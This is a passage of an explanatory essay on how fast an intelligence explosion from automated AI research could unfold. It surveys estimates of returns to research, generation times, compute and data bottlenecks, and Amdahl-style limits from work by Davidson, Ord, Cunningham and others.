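Only the first number is a direct estimate of *r*. The doubling in the second row is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. The cut from 3 to 1.7 is based on an OpenAI study that measured progress at a fixed level of performance. It found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months, whereas Epoch AI had found a doubling every nine months. The remaining adjustments are mostly judgement. A 20% error in the result would remove the acceleration, and each of the first four adjustments changes *r* by more than 20%.

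### How many years of progress might fit into one

Whether *r* is above or below 1 determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how much progress occurs. Eth and Davidson give an example in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If *r* is 0.7 and no work is duplicated, later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. They think this may be comparable to the present pace of AI progress from all sources, including new chips. If *r* is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

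Davidson and Houlden built a simulation to estimate the size of the whole episode. It begins when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's stock of chips then stays constant. Three quantities largely determine what happens next:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software progress becomes on deployment. They use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
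- The returns to research, *r*, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limit is how far software can improve before no further gains are possible. They use 6 to 16 factors of ten, each worth about a year of recent AI progress.

Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the initial speed-up partly on another paper's survey of five AI researchers, whose answers implied that software progress would become about 10 times as fast. The same researchers' estimates of the separate sources of the gain implied a factor of 28. A simple calculation gave a factor of 15, with 30 times as many researchers speeding up progress only 2.8 times, because they duplicate work, and
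having each one think 30 times as fast speeding it up another 5.5 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because they expect weaker AI systems to have already made many of the easy improvements by then.

The distance to the limit is the least certain of the three. They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, and they suppose that training the first fully automated researcher will take about 10²⁸. Matching human efficiency would then reduce the computation needed by four factors of ten. They add another 4 to 10 factors of ten for improvements on human learning, such as better-chosen material and far more of it. They admit that this part involves a lot of guesswork.

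The simulation lowers *r* steadily as software approaches the limit. Davidson and Houlden ran it many times with values drawn at random from these ranges, and got these probabilities:

| Overall AI progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

If better software supplied only half of recent progress, software alone would take six years at its recent pace to match three years of overall progress. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, from the first ChatGPT.

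In the typical case, most of the speed comes from the initial speed-up rather than the feedback afterwards. The simulation multiplies each doubling time by 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)), where *p* is λ adjusted for the need for computing power and has a median of 0.3. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last. Even if *r* never fell, ten doublings would make progress only about 40% faster, and *r* drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit. But an initial speed-up of 8 gives four years of overall progress per year without any further acceleration. So the 60% figure depends more on the assumed initial speed-up than on the returns to research. The 20% chance of ten years' progress in one year, by contrast, usually requires a high *r* and a distant limit.

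Chan and colleagues' example has nearly the opposite shape, with no initial speed-up and each doubling taking 24% less time than the one before. Both examples are versions of one model with an *r* between 1.2 and 1.4, so an estimate of *r* alone leaves out most of what determines how fast an explosion would be.

Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers either. Their simulation treats AI ability as a single quantity and doesn't model how the improvements come about. It leaves out new chips, which would add to progress, and the possibility that an entirely new approach to AI emerges or the present one stalls. When they let the speed-up build gradually before full automation, with higher starting values for *r* and for the distance to the limit, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%. Allowing for the time needed to train new models hardly changed the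 results.

### When acceleration sustains itself

All of these estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and eight other economists ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. They call such an acceleration self-sustaining. Their question applies today, while people still do part of the research.

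Their condition multiplies three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

1. the return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
2. the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable;
3. the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when software efficiency rises by 1%.

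In principle, progress could sustain its own acceleration while people still do some of the work, and full automation would not guarantee that it does.

The economists use 1 for the first number because both software efficiency and research effort seem to have roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the third, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second number then has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

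The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If its researchers became four times as productive over that period, as they reported in the spring of 2026, their productivity rose about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The economists think the fourfold figure is too high, in which case the gain per point was even smaller. They conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

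But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the condition depends on what the latest point is worth. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight had brought all of it, each recent point would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. The real split is probably less extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues agree that the value of a point has been rising.

The threshold is just as uncertain. One cited estimate is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year when post-training is included. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold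 is higher.

In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most useful missing fact is how AI companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents, which the companies know and could publish.

Even if the condition is met, the acceleration may be small. In Davidson and Houlden's typical case, it is self-sustaining but only 3% per doubling, which few people would call an explosion. It might also be brief. If AI can improve only a step that uses half of the computation in training, even eliminating that step's computation would only double training's overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI is likely to be much better at improving some parts of training than others.

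Narrow abilities help to improve algorithms, while broad abilities matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore get better at designing training methods faster and faster while its usefulness to a hospital or a builder rose at the ordinary pace. A system that became extremely good at algorithms might also discover how to learn efficiently after release, and its broad abilities would then accelerate too.

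Even if *r* is below 1 for software, a wider feedback loop could still cause an explosion. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and more research, including research on chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add these channels to the model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and find that growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to singular growth within six years. That is much slower than the 19 months implied by Chan and colleagues' example, but software improvements don't have to sustain the acceleration alone.

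## How long one round of improvement takes

If the doublings in Chan and colleagues' example kept getting shorter at the same rate, software quality would pass every finite level after about 19 months. In the equation behind that figure, each improvement speeds up research as soon as somebody finds it. In reality, a better training method helps only after a company has trained a model with it, tested the model and put it to work. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, by analogy with populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He argues that it is pivotal to how explosive self-improvement could become, and that other researchers have neglected it.

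When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the sound is amplified again each time it returns. If the two are 30 metres apart, each return takes about a tenth of a second, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are so short that a smooth curve describes the rise well enough. In AI development, a step can last months or years, and a smooth curve can then be badly wrong.

Suppose a system's research ability starts at 1, and each round adds the square of its current value. Over five rounds, the ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If each round lasts six months, this takes two and a half years. If the ability instead grows continuously, following *dA/dt* = *A*² with time measured in rounds, it exceeds every finite number by the time the first round would have ended.

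### When growth can run off to infinity

Let *T*ₙ be the length of round *n*, and let Δ*A*ₙ be the ability that the round adds. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The round lengths *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite time.
2. The gains Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … add up to more than any finite number.

The proof has three cases. If the round lengths don't add up to a finite time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, ability never passes a fixed ceiling, however many rounds there are. If the round lengths add up to a finite time but the total gain has no limit, ability passes any given level after finitely many rounds, and all the rounds finish by a fixed date.

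Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of a model by the American researcher Ray Solomonoff. In this version, AI does all the work needed to double the speed of computers, and each doubling makes the AI work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, and the model sets no limit on the number of doublings, so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

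For the original model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and would halve every two years once artificial researchers matched the whole computer-science community. He supposed that machines equal to that community would eventually cost $100 million. If people then spent $10 million a year on more of them, the equations reached infinity after about 11 years. Solomonoff noted that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but he thought hundredfold growth over those 11 years was very likely.

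The infinity disappears if the rounds have a minimum length. In Ord's version, suppose no doubling can take less than six months because somebody has to manufacture the new chips. After four years, computers are 16 times as fast, and from then on their speed quadruples every year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

Even if rounds shrink towards zero, they may shrink too slowly for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If round *n* takes 1/*n* of a year, so that rounds last 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on, about 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years, but the total time still grows without limit as more rounds are added.

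Singular growth isn't necessarily fast. Ord compares two loops. I have given each a first round of one year and a starting ability of 1. In one, round *n* takes 1/*n* of a year and multiplies ability *A* by 2^*A*. After four rounds, or 25 months, ability is a number with 620 digits, yet the growth is not singular. In the other, round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/*n* to ability. This growth is singular, but ability takes about a century to become infinite and is only about 70 after fifty years. For anyone living through it, the minimum length of a round and the gain from each would matter much more than whether the growth was singular.

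### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

Growth is exponential if ability rises by the same percentage in every period. If that percentage keeps rising without limit, ability eventually overtakes every exponential curve.

In the equation that economists usually use, the speed of improvement is proportional to some power of ability, and any power above 1 makes ability infinite by a fixed date. A power closer to 1 only delays that date. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, calculated that ability starting at 1 becomes infinite at time 1 if the power is 2, at time 10 if it is 1.1, and at time 100 if it is 1.01.

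When every round of improvement takes the same amount of time, ability can grow faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite on any date. Suppose a system improves by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. It becomes about 310 times as good in the first year and a further 260,000 times as good in the second. This growth eventually overtakes growth at any fixed monthly rate. Ord therefore regards this kind of growth as the default, whereas it is an unusual case in the smooth equations.

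A company that saw its monthly growth rate rising couldn't conclude that it was heading for a singularity. A falling doubling time wouldn't show this either, because doubling time depends on both the length of a round and the gain from it. A loop that doubles ability in each one-second round has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in each two-second round.

The difference matters for Chan and colleagues' example, where the ninth doubling takes about half a month. If a round still took three months, each round would have to produce at least six doublings, a 64-fold improvement, without help from the improvements made along the way. Some software gains, such as a way to run the same model with less computation, could help with further improvements within days, but gains that require a new model would take longer. The last few doublings in the example are therefore plausible only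 if rounds have become much shorter by then.

### From seconds to decades

AI developers have several loops available, and their lengths differ enormously. The figures here are rough:

| What the loop improves | Length of a round | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold | Seconds, plus testing | Writing and trying out new code |
| The weights, through post-training | Days or weeks | Practice, training and checks on other skills |
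| The weights, through pretraining | Three months or more | The full training run |
| Chips | Years | Manufacturing, and building data centres |
| The machines that make chips | Decades | Inventing a new way to print circuits |

The hardware loops may also slow down as they grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to get the new hardware running. OpenAI's stock of computing hardware was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

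The fastest improvement loops change the least of the system. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* observes that most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly. In one example, from *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved an agent built around gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The agent had to read descriptions of Chinese criminal cases and choose the correct charge from 191 possibilities. Claude first rewrote only the scaffold, raising accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, mostly by building and tuning a conventional statistical text classifier. When progress stalled, Claude switched to training the model's weights, and accuracy rose to 70.1%.

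Training the weights also improved on the scaffold's results in two other tasks, one in chip programming and one in biology. But none of the three tasks was AI research, and Claude, which made the improvements, never changed. So the experiment is good evidence that a scaffold loop can run out of gains, but it didn't test recursion.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that gains must shrink as long as the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same. They hypothesize that rewriting the scaffold, for example by adding a new tool or test, can enlarge this set for a while, but that a frozen model eventually imposes a ceiling. Running more copies of the model doesn't remove this ceiling. When they ran 30 agents from one family of models on 55 tasks, most of the agents failed on 23 of the tasks, and there was at least one task that no agent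 solved.

### The wait for a training run

Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important slow step in the software loop, but say there is no direct evidence of how much these runs would slow progress. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates the effect in two ways, with very different results.

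Suppose that, if new models took no time to train, software would have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled. To double the pace of the whole loop, a company also has to halve its training time. It can do this with one more doubling of training efficiency, which lets it train an equally capable model with half the computation. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally much greater if progress was going to be extremely explosive. If one doubling of software would have been enough to double the pace, the company now needs two, so acceleration takes about twice as long.

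The other is a spreadsheet model that starts when AI takes over all the research. Software is by then improving about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025. The model counts the months until software quality becomes infinite, which Forethought uses only as a finishing line:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, if the first run took 30 days | Retraining, if the first run took 100 days |
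|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long here, because training runs are still long when the explosion begins. The short calculation assumes that companies have already been shortening them as research sped up. Training runs are therefore a bigger obstacle to a takeoff that begins suddenly than to one that builds up over years.

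Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated that training runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, because a company that started later could use better methods and chips and still finish with a better model. If that trend continued, companies would reach the nine-month limit around 2027.

The best length for a training run depends on how fast methods and chips improve. If a company wants the best possible model by a certain date, it has to start a run of *T* years *T* years earlier, with the methods and chips of that time. If these improve by a factor of *e*^*g* each year, the value of the run is proportional to *T*·*e*^(−*gT*), which is highest when *T* = 1/*g*. With Epoch AI's estimates of threefold yearly progress in algorithms and 1.35-fold progress in hardware, *g* is about 1.4 and the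 best length is 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, *g* would be about 11.3 and the best length would fall to about one month.

So companies would have a strong reason to shorten their runs as research accelerated, even if nobody had planned for an explosion. This makes the 30-day column in the table a better guide than the 100-day one, unless automation arrives so suddenly that a long run is already under way.

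### What continual learning would change

A system that kept learning in its weights could use what it had learned without waiting for a new training run. An agent that repairs training runs, for example, could apply a lesson the day after learning it. If the lesson made it a better researcher, its research would also improve from that day. For improvements of this kind, the generation time could fall from months to days.

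How much shorter rounds would speed up progress depends on the gain from each round. Suppose each round makes a system 20% better at research. With six-month rounds, it is 1.44 times as good after a year (1.2²). With monthly rounds, it is about 8.9 times as good (1.2¹²). But if rounds are weekly and each brings only a 1% gain, the system is about 1.7 times as good after a year (1.01⁵²). Each weekly round would have to bring a gain of about 4.3% to match monthly rounds of 20%.

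Shorter rounds will often bring smaller gains, because less research fits into them. If six months of research improves a system by 20%, two such rounds improve it 1.44-fold in a year. If the company instead divides each round into 26 weekly gains of 0.77%, the system improves 1.49-fold, slightly more because each gain is put to use sooner. Researchers also keep working while a model trains, so removing the wait for training saves less time than the full length of the run.

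Using improvements sooner helps much more when growth is already accelerating. In the example where each six-month round adds the square of the system's ability, ability reaches 6 after a year. If the company instead runs three-month rounds that each add half the square, ability reaches about 24 in the same time.

A fast loop, such as a system updating its own weights, may also eventually run out of gains while a slower one continues. Suppose a new base model arrives every six months and is 20% better than the last, and that learning on the job can make any of them up to 30% better. With the full 30%, the company stays about nine months ahead of where it would otherwise be. But its systems still improve only 1.44-fold a year, because that growth comes from the new base models. Continual learning would raise the growth rate only if the extra 30% helped the company make better base models or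 make them sooner.

I think that is likely to some extent, since the extra ability is in research. But it means the length of a pretraining run could still limit progress even once AI systems can learn every day.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, because every kind of improvement seems to need some minimum time. If each round also brings about the same percentage gain, he expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases:

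- People do the research, and AI ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
- Rounds reach their minimum length, and ability grows exponentially again, now at machine speed.
- Ability approaches a limit, and growth levels off.

For example, suppose each round makes the system 20% better, the first takes six months, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before. If this continued forever, the rounds would total 60 months, so ability would become infinite after five years. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds reach that length after 50 months, when the system is about 22 times as good as at the start. After five years it is about 137 times as good and improving 8.9-fold a year. In the early years, progress accelerates identically in both cases.

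Growth stops accelerating once the rounds reach their minimum length, but most of the progress could come after that. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would continue until it produced the best possible intelligence. It could level off at the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow, or earlier because of some limitation in the system that started it.

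METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before. This would fit the beginning of the second phase, but the same speedup could also occur if researchers achieved more in rounds of the same length. The published evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Chan and colleagues similarly want companies to report how much training runs and experiments slow their progress. Companies would also have to report the gain from each round, since weekly rounds that each gain 1% produce much slower progress than monthly rounds that each gain 20%.

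An AI system that updates every day has no obvious generations to time, so a company could instead report the feedback delay in Burtsev's model. With a reproduction number of 1.1, cutting that delay from six months to one would reduce the minimum time for a lead to double from 3.6 years to about seven months.

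## What could hold the process back: compute, data and tasks that resist automation

Like diminishing returns and long training runs, a shortage of chips, data or human labor could slow the loop down. AI researchers, human or artificial, need chips to test their ideas on and data to learn from, and for now they need people to do the tasks that AI can't. A company short of one of these may be able to make up for it with the others, and most of the disagreement is about how much.

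### Whether researchers can replace chips

Suppose a company has enough chips to test ten ideas a week, and AI gives it a hundred times as many researchers. If every idea needs its own test, the company still tests only ten a week, and the extra researchers achieve almost nothing. Economists would call labour and compute complements in this case. But the researchers might work out in advance which ideas will fail, or design tests that need a tenth of the computation. To the extent that this works, labour can replace compute, and economists call the two substitutes.

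The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows what happens to research effort if labour grows a hundredfold, compute doesn't grow at all, and the two start out equally important:

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
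| 2.58 | About 35 times | No limit |

The row for σ = 1 follows the square-root rule in Cotra's model. When σ is below 1, there is a ceiling no matter how many researchers the company has.

In an explosion driven by software alone, AI labour would grow enormously while the stock of chips stayed about the same, so whether one could happen depends heavily on σ. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out that if σ is above 1, the explosion needs only returns to research above 1. If σ is below 1, new ideas would have to become so much easier to find as software improved that a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves. They find that fairly implausible, and the long history of ideas getting harder to find supports them.

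They estimated σ from how companies responded to changing prices. If a company spends a larger share of its budget on an input when it gets cheaper, the company is probably using it to replace something else. If the share rises when the input gets more expensive, the company probably can't do without it.

Their data covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It has 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a commercial database, and wages from financial statements, job adverts and salary websites. They based the price of compute on the cost of renting chips.

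They then measured compute in two ways. When they counted operations, σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. When they counted how many experiments the company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labour and large experiments perfect complements.

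The same history supports opposite answers because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Suppose that in one year wages stay the same, the price of an operation halves, and the largest training run grows fourfold. An experiment as big as the largest run then costs twice as much as before. If a company raises compute's share of its research budget from 50% to 60%, it has shifted spending towards something that became cheaper per operation but more expensive per large experiment.

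Neither estimate is very solid. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate from Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on experiments and 10% on the final training of released models. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong.

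The assumption affects the second estimate more. It keeps the number of large experiments constant from year to year and puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the equation's almost perfect fit to the data is less impressive than it looks.

The first estimate also depends on the data and method used. It fell to 1.49 with only the data from 2020 onwards, with a standard error of 0.67, so a value below 1 is quite possible. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, though they describe the results of all these checks as similar. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

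### Whether small experiments are enough

Which of the two measures to use depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude that if experiments do have to grow, the limited data available suggests a software-driven explosion isn't possible. Better algorithms don't remove the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training runs by the same proportion.

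The evidence is mixed on whether small tests can stand in for full-size ones. Some methods, such as the Transformer, bring much larger gains in large models than in small ones, so a small test can badly underestimate them. But researchers can already train a series of small models and predict the loss of a much larger one fairly well. Whitfill and Wu point out that if a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. If that ratio stays fixed, the gain comes only once and doesn't change their conclusion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests, the effect would be like that of a steadily growing supply of chips.

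Some improvements require almost no large experiments. If a change lets a program do the same calculation in less time, the company can confirm that it helps without training a huge model. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found improvements of this sort and cut the training time of a language model by 1%. But such gains are often tightly limited. Cunningham and colleagues note that a low-level program that already gets half of what the chip can deliver can become at most twice as fast.

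Compute looks like the most serious limit on a software-driven explosion. Even Forethought, in an essay arguing that data won't stop one, accepts that software progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, and that this could "very plausibly block" the explosion. The supply of chips and power isn't assured. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

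### Why some skills are quick to learn and others slow

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028. Developers have responded by training models on their own attempts, which works best where a computer can check the result. A model can write a thousand versions of a program in an afternoon, and each can be tested within seconds. For a model learning to run a business, the result of a decision might take a year to appear, and even then it would be unclear whether the decision or the economy caused it.

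In AI research, agents can change some training code, run it and see whether the model improves. Forethought adds that an AI company has complete access to its AI researchers' work environment, so it can study their mistakes and build exercises to correct them. But there is far more data showing how to write code than showing good research taste. Forethought therefore thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the full automation of AI research, though it doesn't expect this to stop an intelligence explosion that has already begun.

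Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a broader argument about everything outside AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Tom Reed's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need for practising most things.
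3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap, because nobody can check a simulation of a task they don't yet understand.
5. So models have to get the missing experience by working in the real economy, which is slow.

The second step is stronger than it may seem. Much has been written about almost every job, but Reed argues that most of it describes the work and doesn't record anyone doing it. Code is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. He thinks training a language model for most other work is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. His example is the card game Dominion. There is plenty of strategy advice online, and Claude can write convincingly about the game but doesn't play it very well.

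The fourth step relies partly on an idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of customers choose, and that information doesn't exist until they choose. Reed compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, and the other players make the plan useless within about five minutes.

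He concludes that an AI system improving itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its tests but not much better at anything else. This is a good reason to doubt that automating AI research would quickly produce a system that is excellent at politics or management, but a weaker reason to doubt the self-improvement loop, which needs only a system that is good at AI research.

### How continual learning changes the data problem

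Continual learning seems to answer Reed's argument, since a system that learned on the job could collect the missing experience as it worked. Reed replies that automated researchers would struggle to invent a good method for continual learning, because they would have no varied set of real problems on which to compare methods.

Forethought answers that learning methods carry over to new fields much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered each game. The Transformer, developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. An AI company could develop a learning method on coding and mathematics, test it on accounting software and online games, and keep improving it until it worked on tasks it hadn't been tried on. This seems right, and it largely answers Reed's objection about the method.

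It doesn't remove the need for experience, however. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience of that job. The recordings would show very well how people do the work, but they would capture only the consequences that appeared within those four months. They might include a thousand managers choosing whom to hire, but almost nothing about how the new employees turned out.

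Extra copies of a system help with rare situations, but they don't make slow results arrive sooner. If learning to run a company takes ten lessons, each building on the one before, and each result takes a year, a million agents still need ten years. Another obstacle is that the world keeps changing, so a system that goes on learning after release would spend part of its effort just keeping up, as Nathan Lambert pointed out in April 2025 in *State of play of AI progress*, an essay in his newsletter, Interconnects.

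Continual learning would therefore widen the range of things AI could learn, but some of that learning could happen only as fast as results arrive from the real world. This limit hardly matters for an agent that repairs training runs, because it finds out within hours or days whether a repair worked. It matters much more for an agent deciding which line of research a company should follow for the next two years.

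### When there is no human work left to learn from

Data could become a problem again after AI overtakes human researchers. AI companies now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI does the work better than any expert, people can't supply better demonstrations, and AI systems have to make their own by spending longer on each problem.

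New methods cause a similar difficulty. Today's models understand the Transformer because they trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist yet for models to learn from. Forethought thinks AI might match people at research that uses the old methods, then fall behind people again when using the methods it has just invented.

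Forethought expects both problems to slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they should lengthen every round by about the same proportion. Suppose successive rounds would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and each is still a quarter shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if the two problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

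That depends on the extra difficulty staying constant. In this example, if the first round took 50% longer, the second 100% longer and the third about 167% longer, every round would last 18 months and progress would not accelerate. The extra difficulty might grow if each new method were further from anything in human writing than the one before, or shrink because a system that learns well from a few examples would need fewer tutorials. Nobody has evidence about which is more likely.

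### The last tenth of the work

As long as people do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, because the whole job can't take less time than their part of it. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law, and Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If AI does a share *f* of the work *S* times as fast, the whole job becomes

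1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

times as fast. Duraisamy's own example is that making 40% of the work 90 times as fast speeds up the whole by only about 65%. Other values give:

| Share of work AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making AI faster brings little benefit when it can do only half the work, but a great deal when it can do 99%. A company might therefore see only a modest acceleration for years, then a very large one as AI takes over the last few per cent.

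The tenfold limit also assumes that no amount of one task can make up for too little of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general formula. If AI labour is unlimited and can do a share α of the tasks, the most that research can speed up is

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where σ, between 0 and 1, now measures how easily one research task can replace another. With a tenth of the tasks left to people, the limit is 10 when σ is close to 0, but 100 when σ is 0.5 and 100,000 when σ is 0.8. So a small human share may or may not be a serious obstacle, and it is hard to tell without knowing σ.

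Suppose people are much better than AI at picking the most promising of ten experiments. If AI can set up all ten for almost nothing, a company can run them all instead of choosing, but this takes ten times as many chips as running one. A company short of chips might instead get by if its researchers chose their experiments better. If its AI systems had poor judgement and its supply of chips had stopped growing, it could not use either approach.

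*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents a general model in which AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

### When automation moves faster than the bottleneck

The limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. If people's share of the work halves every year, from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%, the limit in the simple version rises from 10 to 20 and then 40. How quickly people's share shrinks may therefore matter more than its size at any one time.

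Davidson and colleagues modelled research on both software and hardware. As Chan and colleagues summarise the result, an explosion is possible in principle if AI automates research in both fields quickly enough, even though some tasks still slow the research. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, explosive growth requires each dollar the economy spends on running AI to return more than a dollar of output. A dollar fully reinvested for ten rounds grows to about $2.59 if each dollar returns $1.10, but shrinks to about 35 cents if each returns 90 cents.

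The important assumption is that automation stays fast. Companies will presumably automate the easiest tasks first, so cutting the unautomated share of the work from 5% to 2.5% could take much longer than cutting it from 10% to 5%. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will delay the rest. Anthropic's index can't yet provide much evidence, because in August 2026 Claude led only about a quarter of the company's model development, which was still far from the last tenth of the work.

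### Research that has to happen in order

Even if AI could do everything, running a million copies wouldn't necessarily make research a million times as fast. Suppose a project consists of 100 experiments that take a day each, and 20 of them must run in sequence because each depends on the result of the one before. One team needs 100 days. Five teams need at least 20 days, and adding more teams can't lower that minimum.

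The economist Philip Trammell examined this problem in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026). Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually infer the returns to research from historical growth rates. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that a limit on parallel work adds another parameter to the model, so those growth rates are no longer enough to make the forecast. Two fields that grew at the same rate in the past could progress very differently in the future if one had many more steps that have to happen in order.

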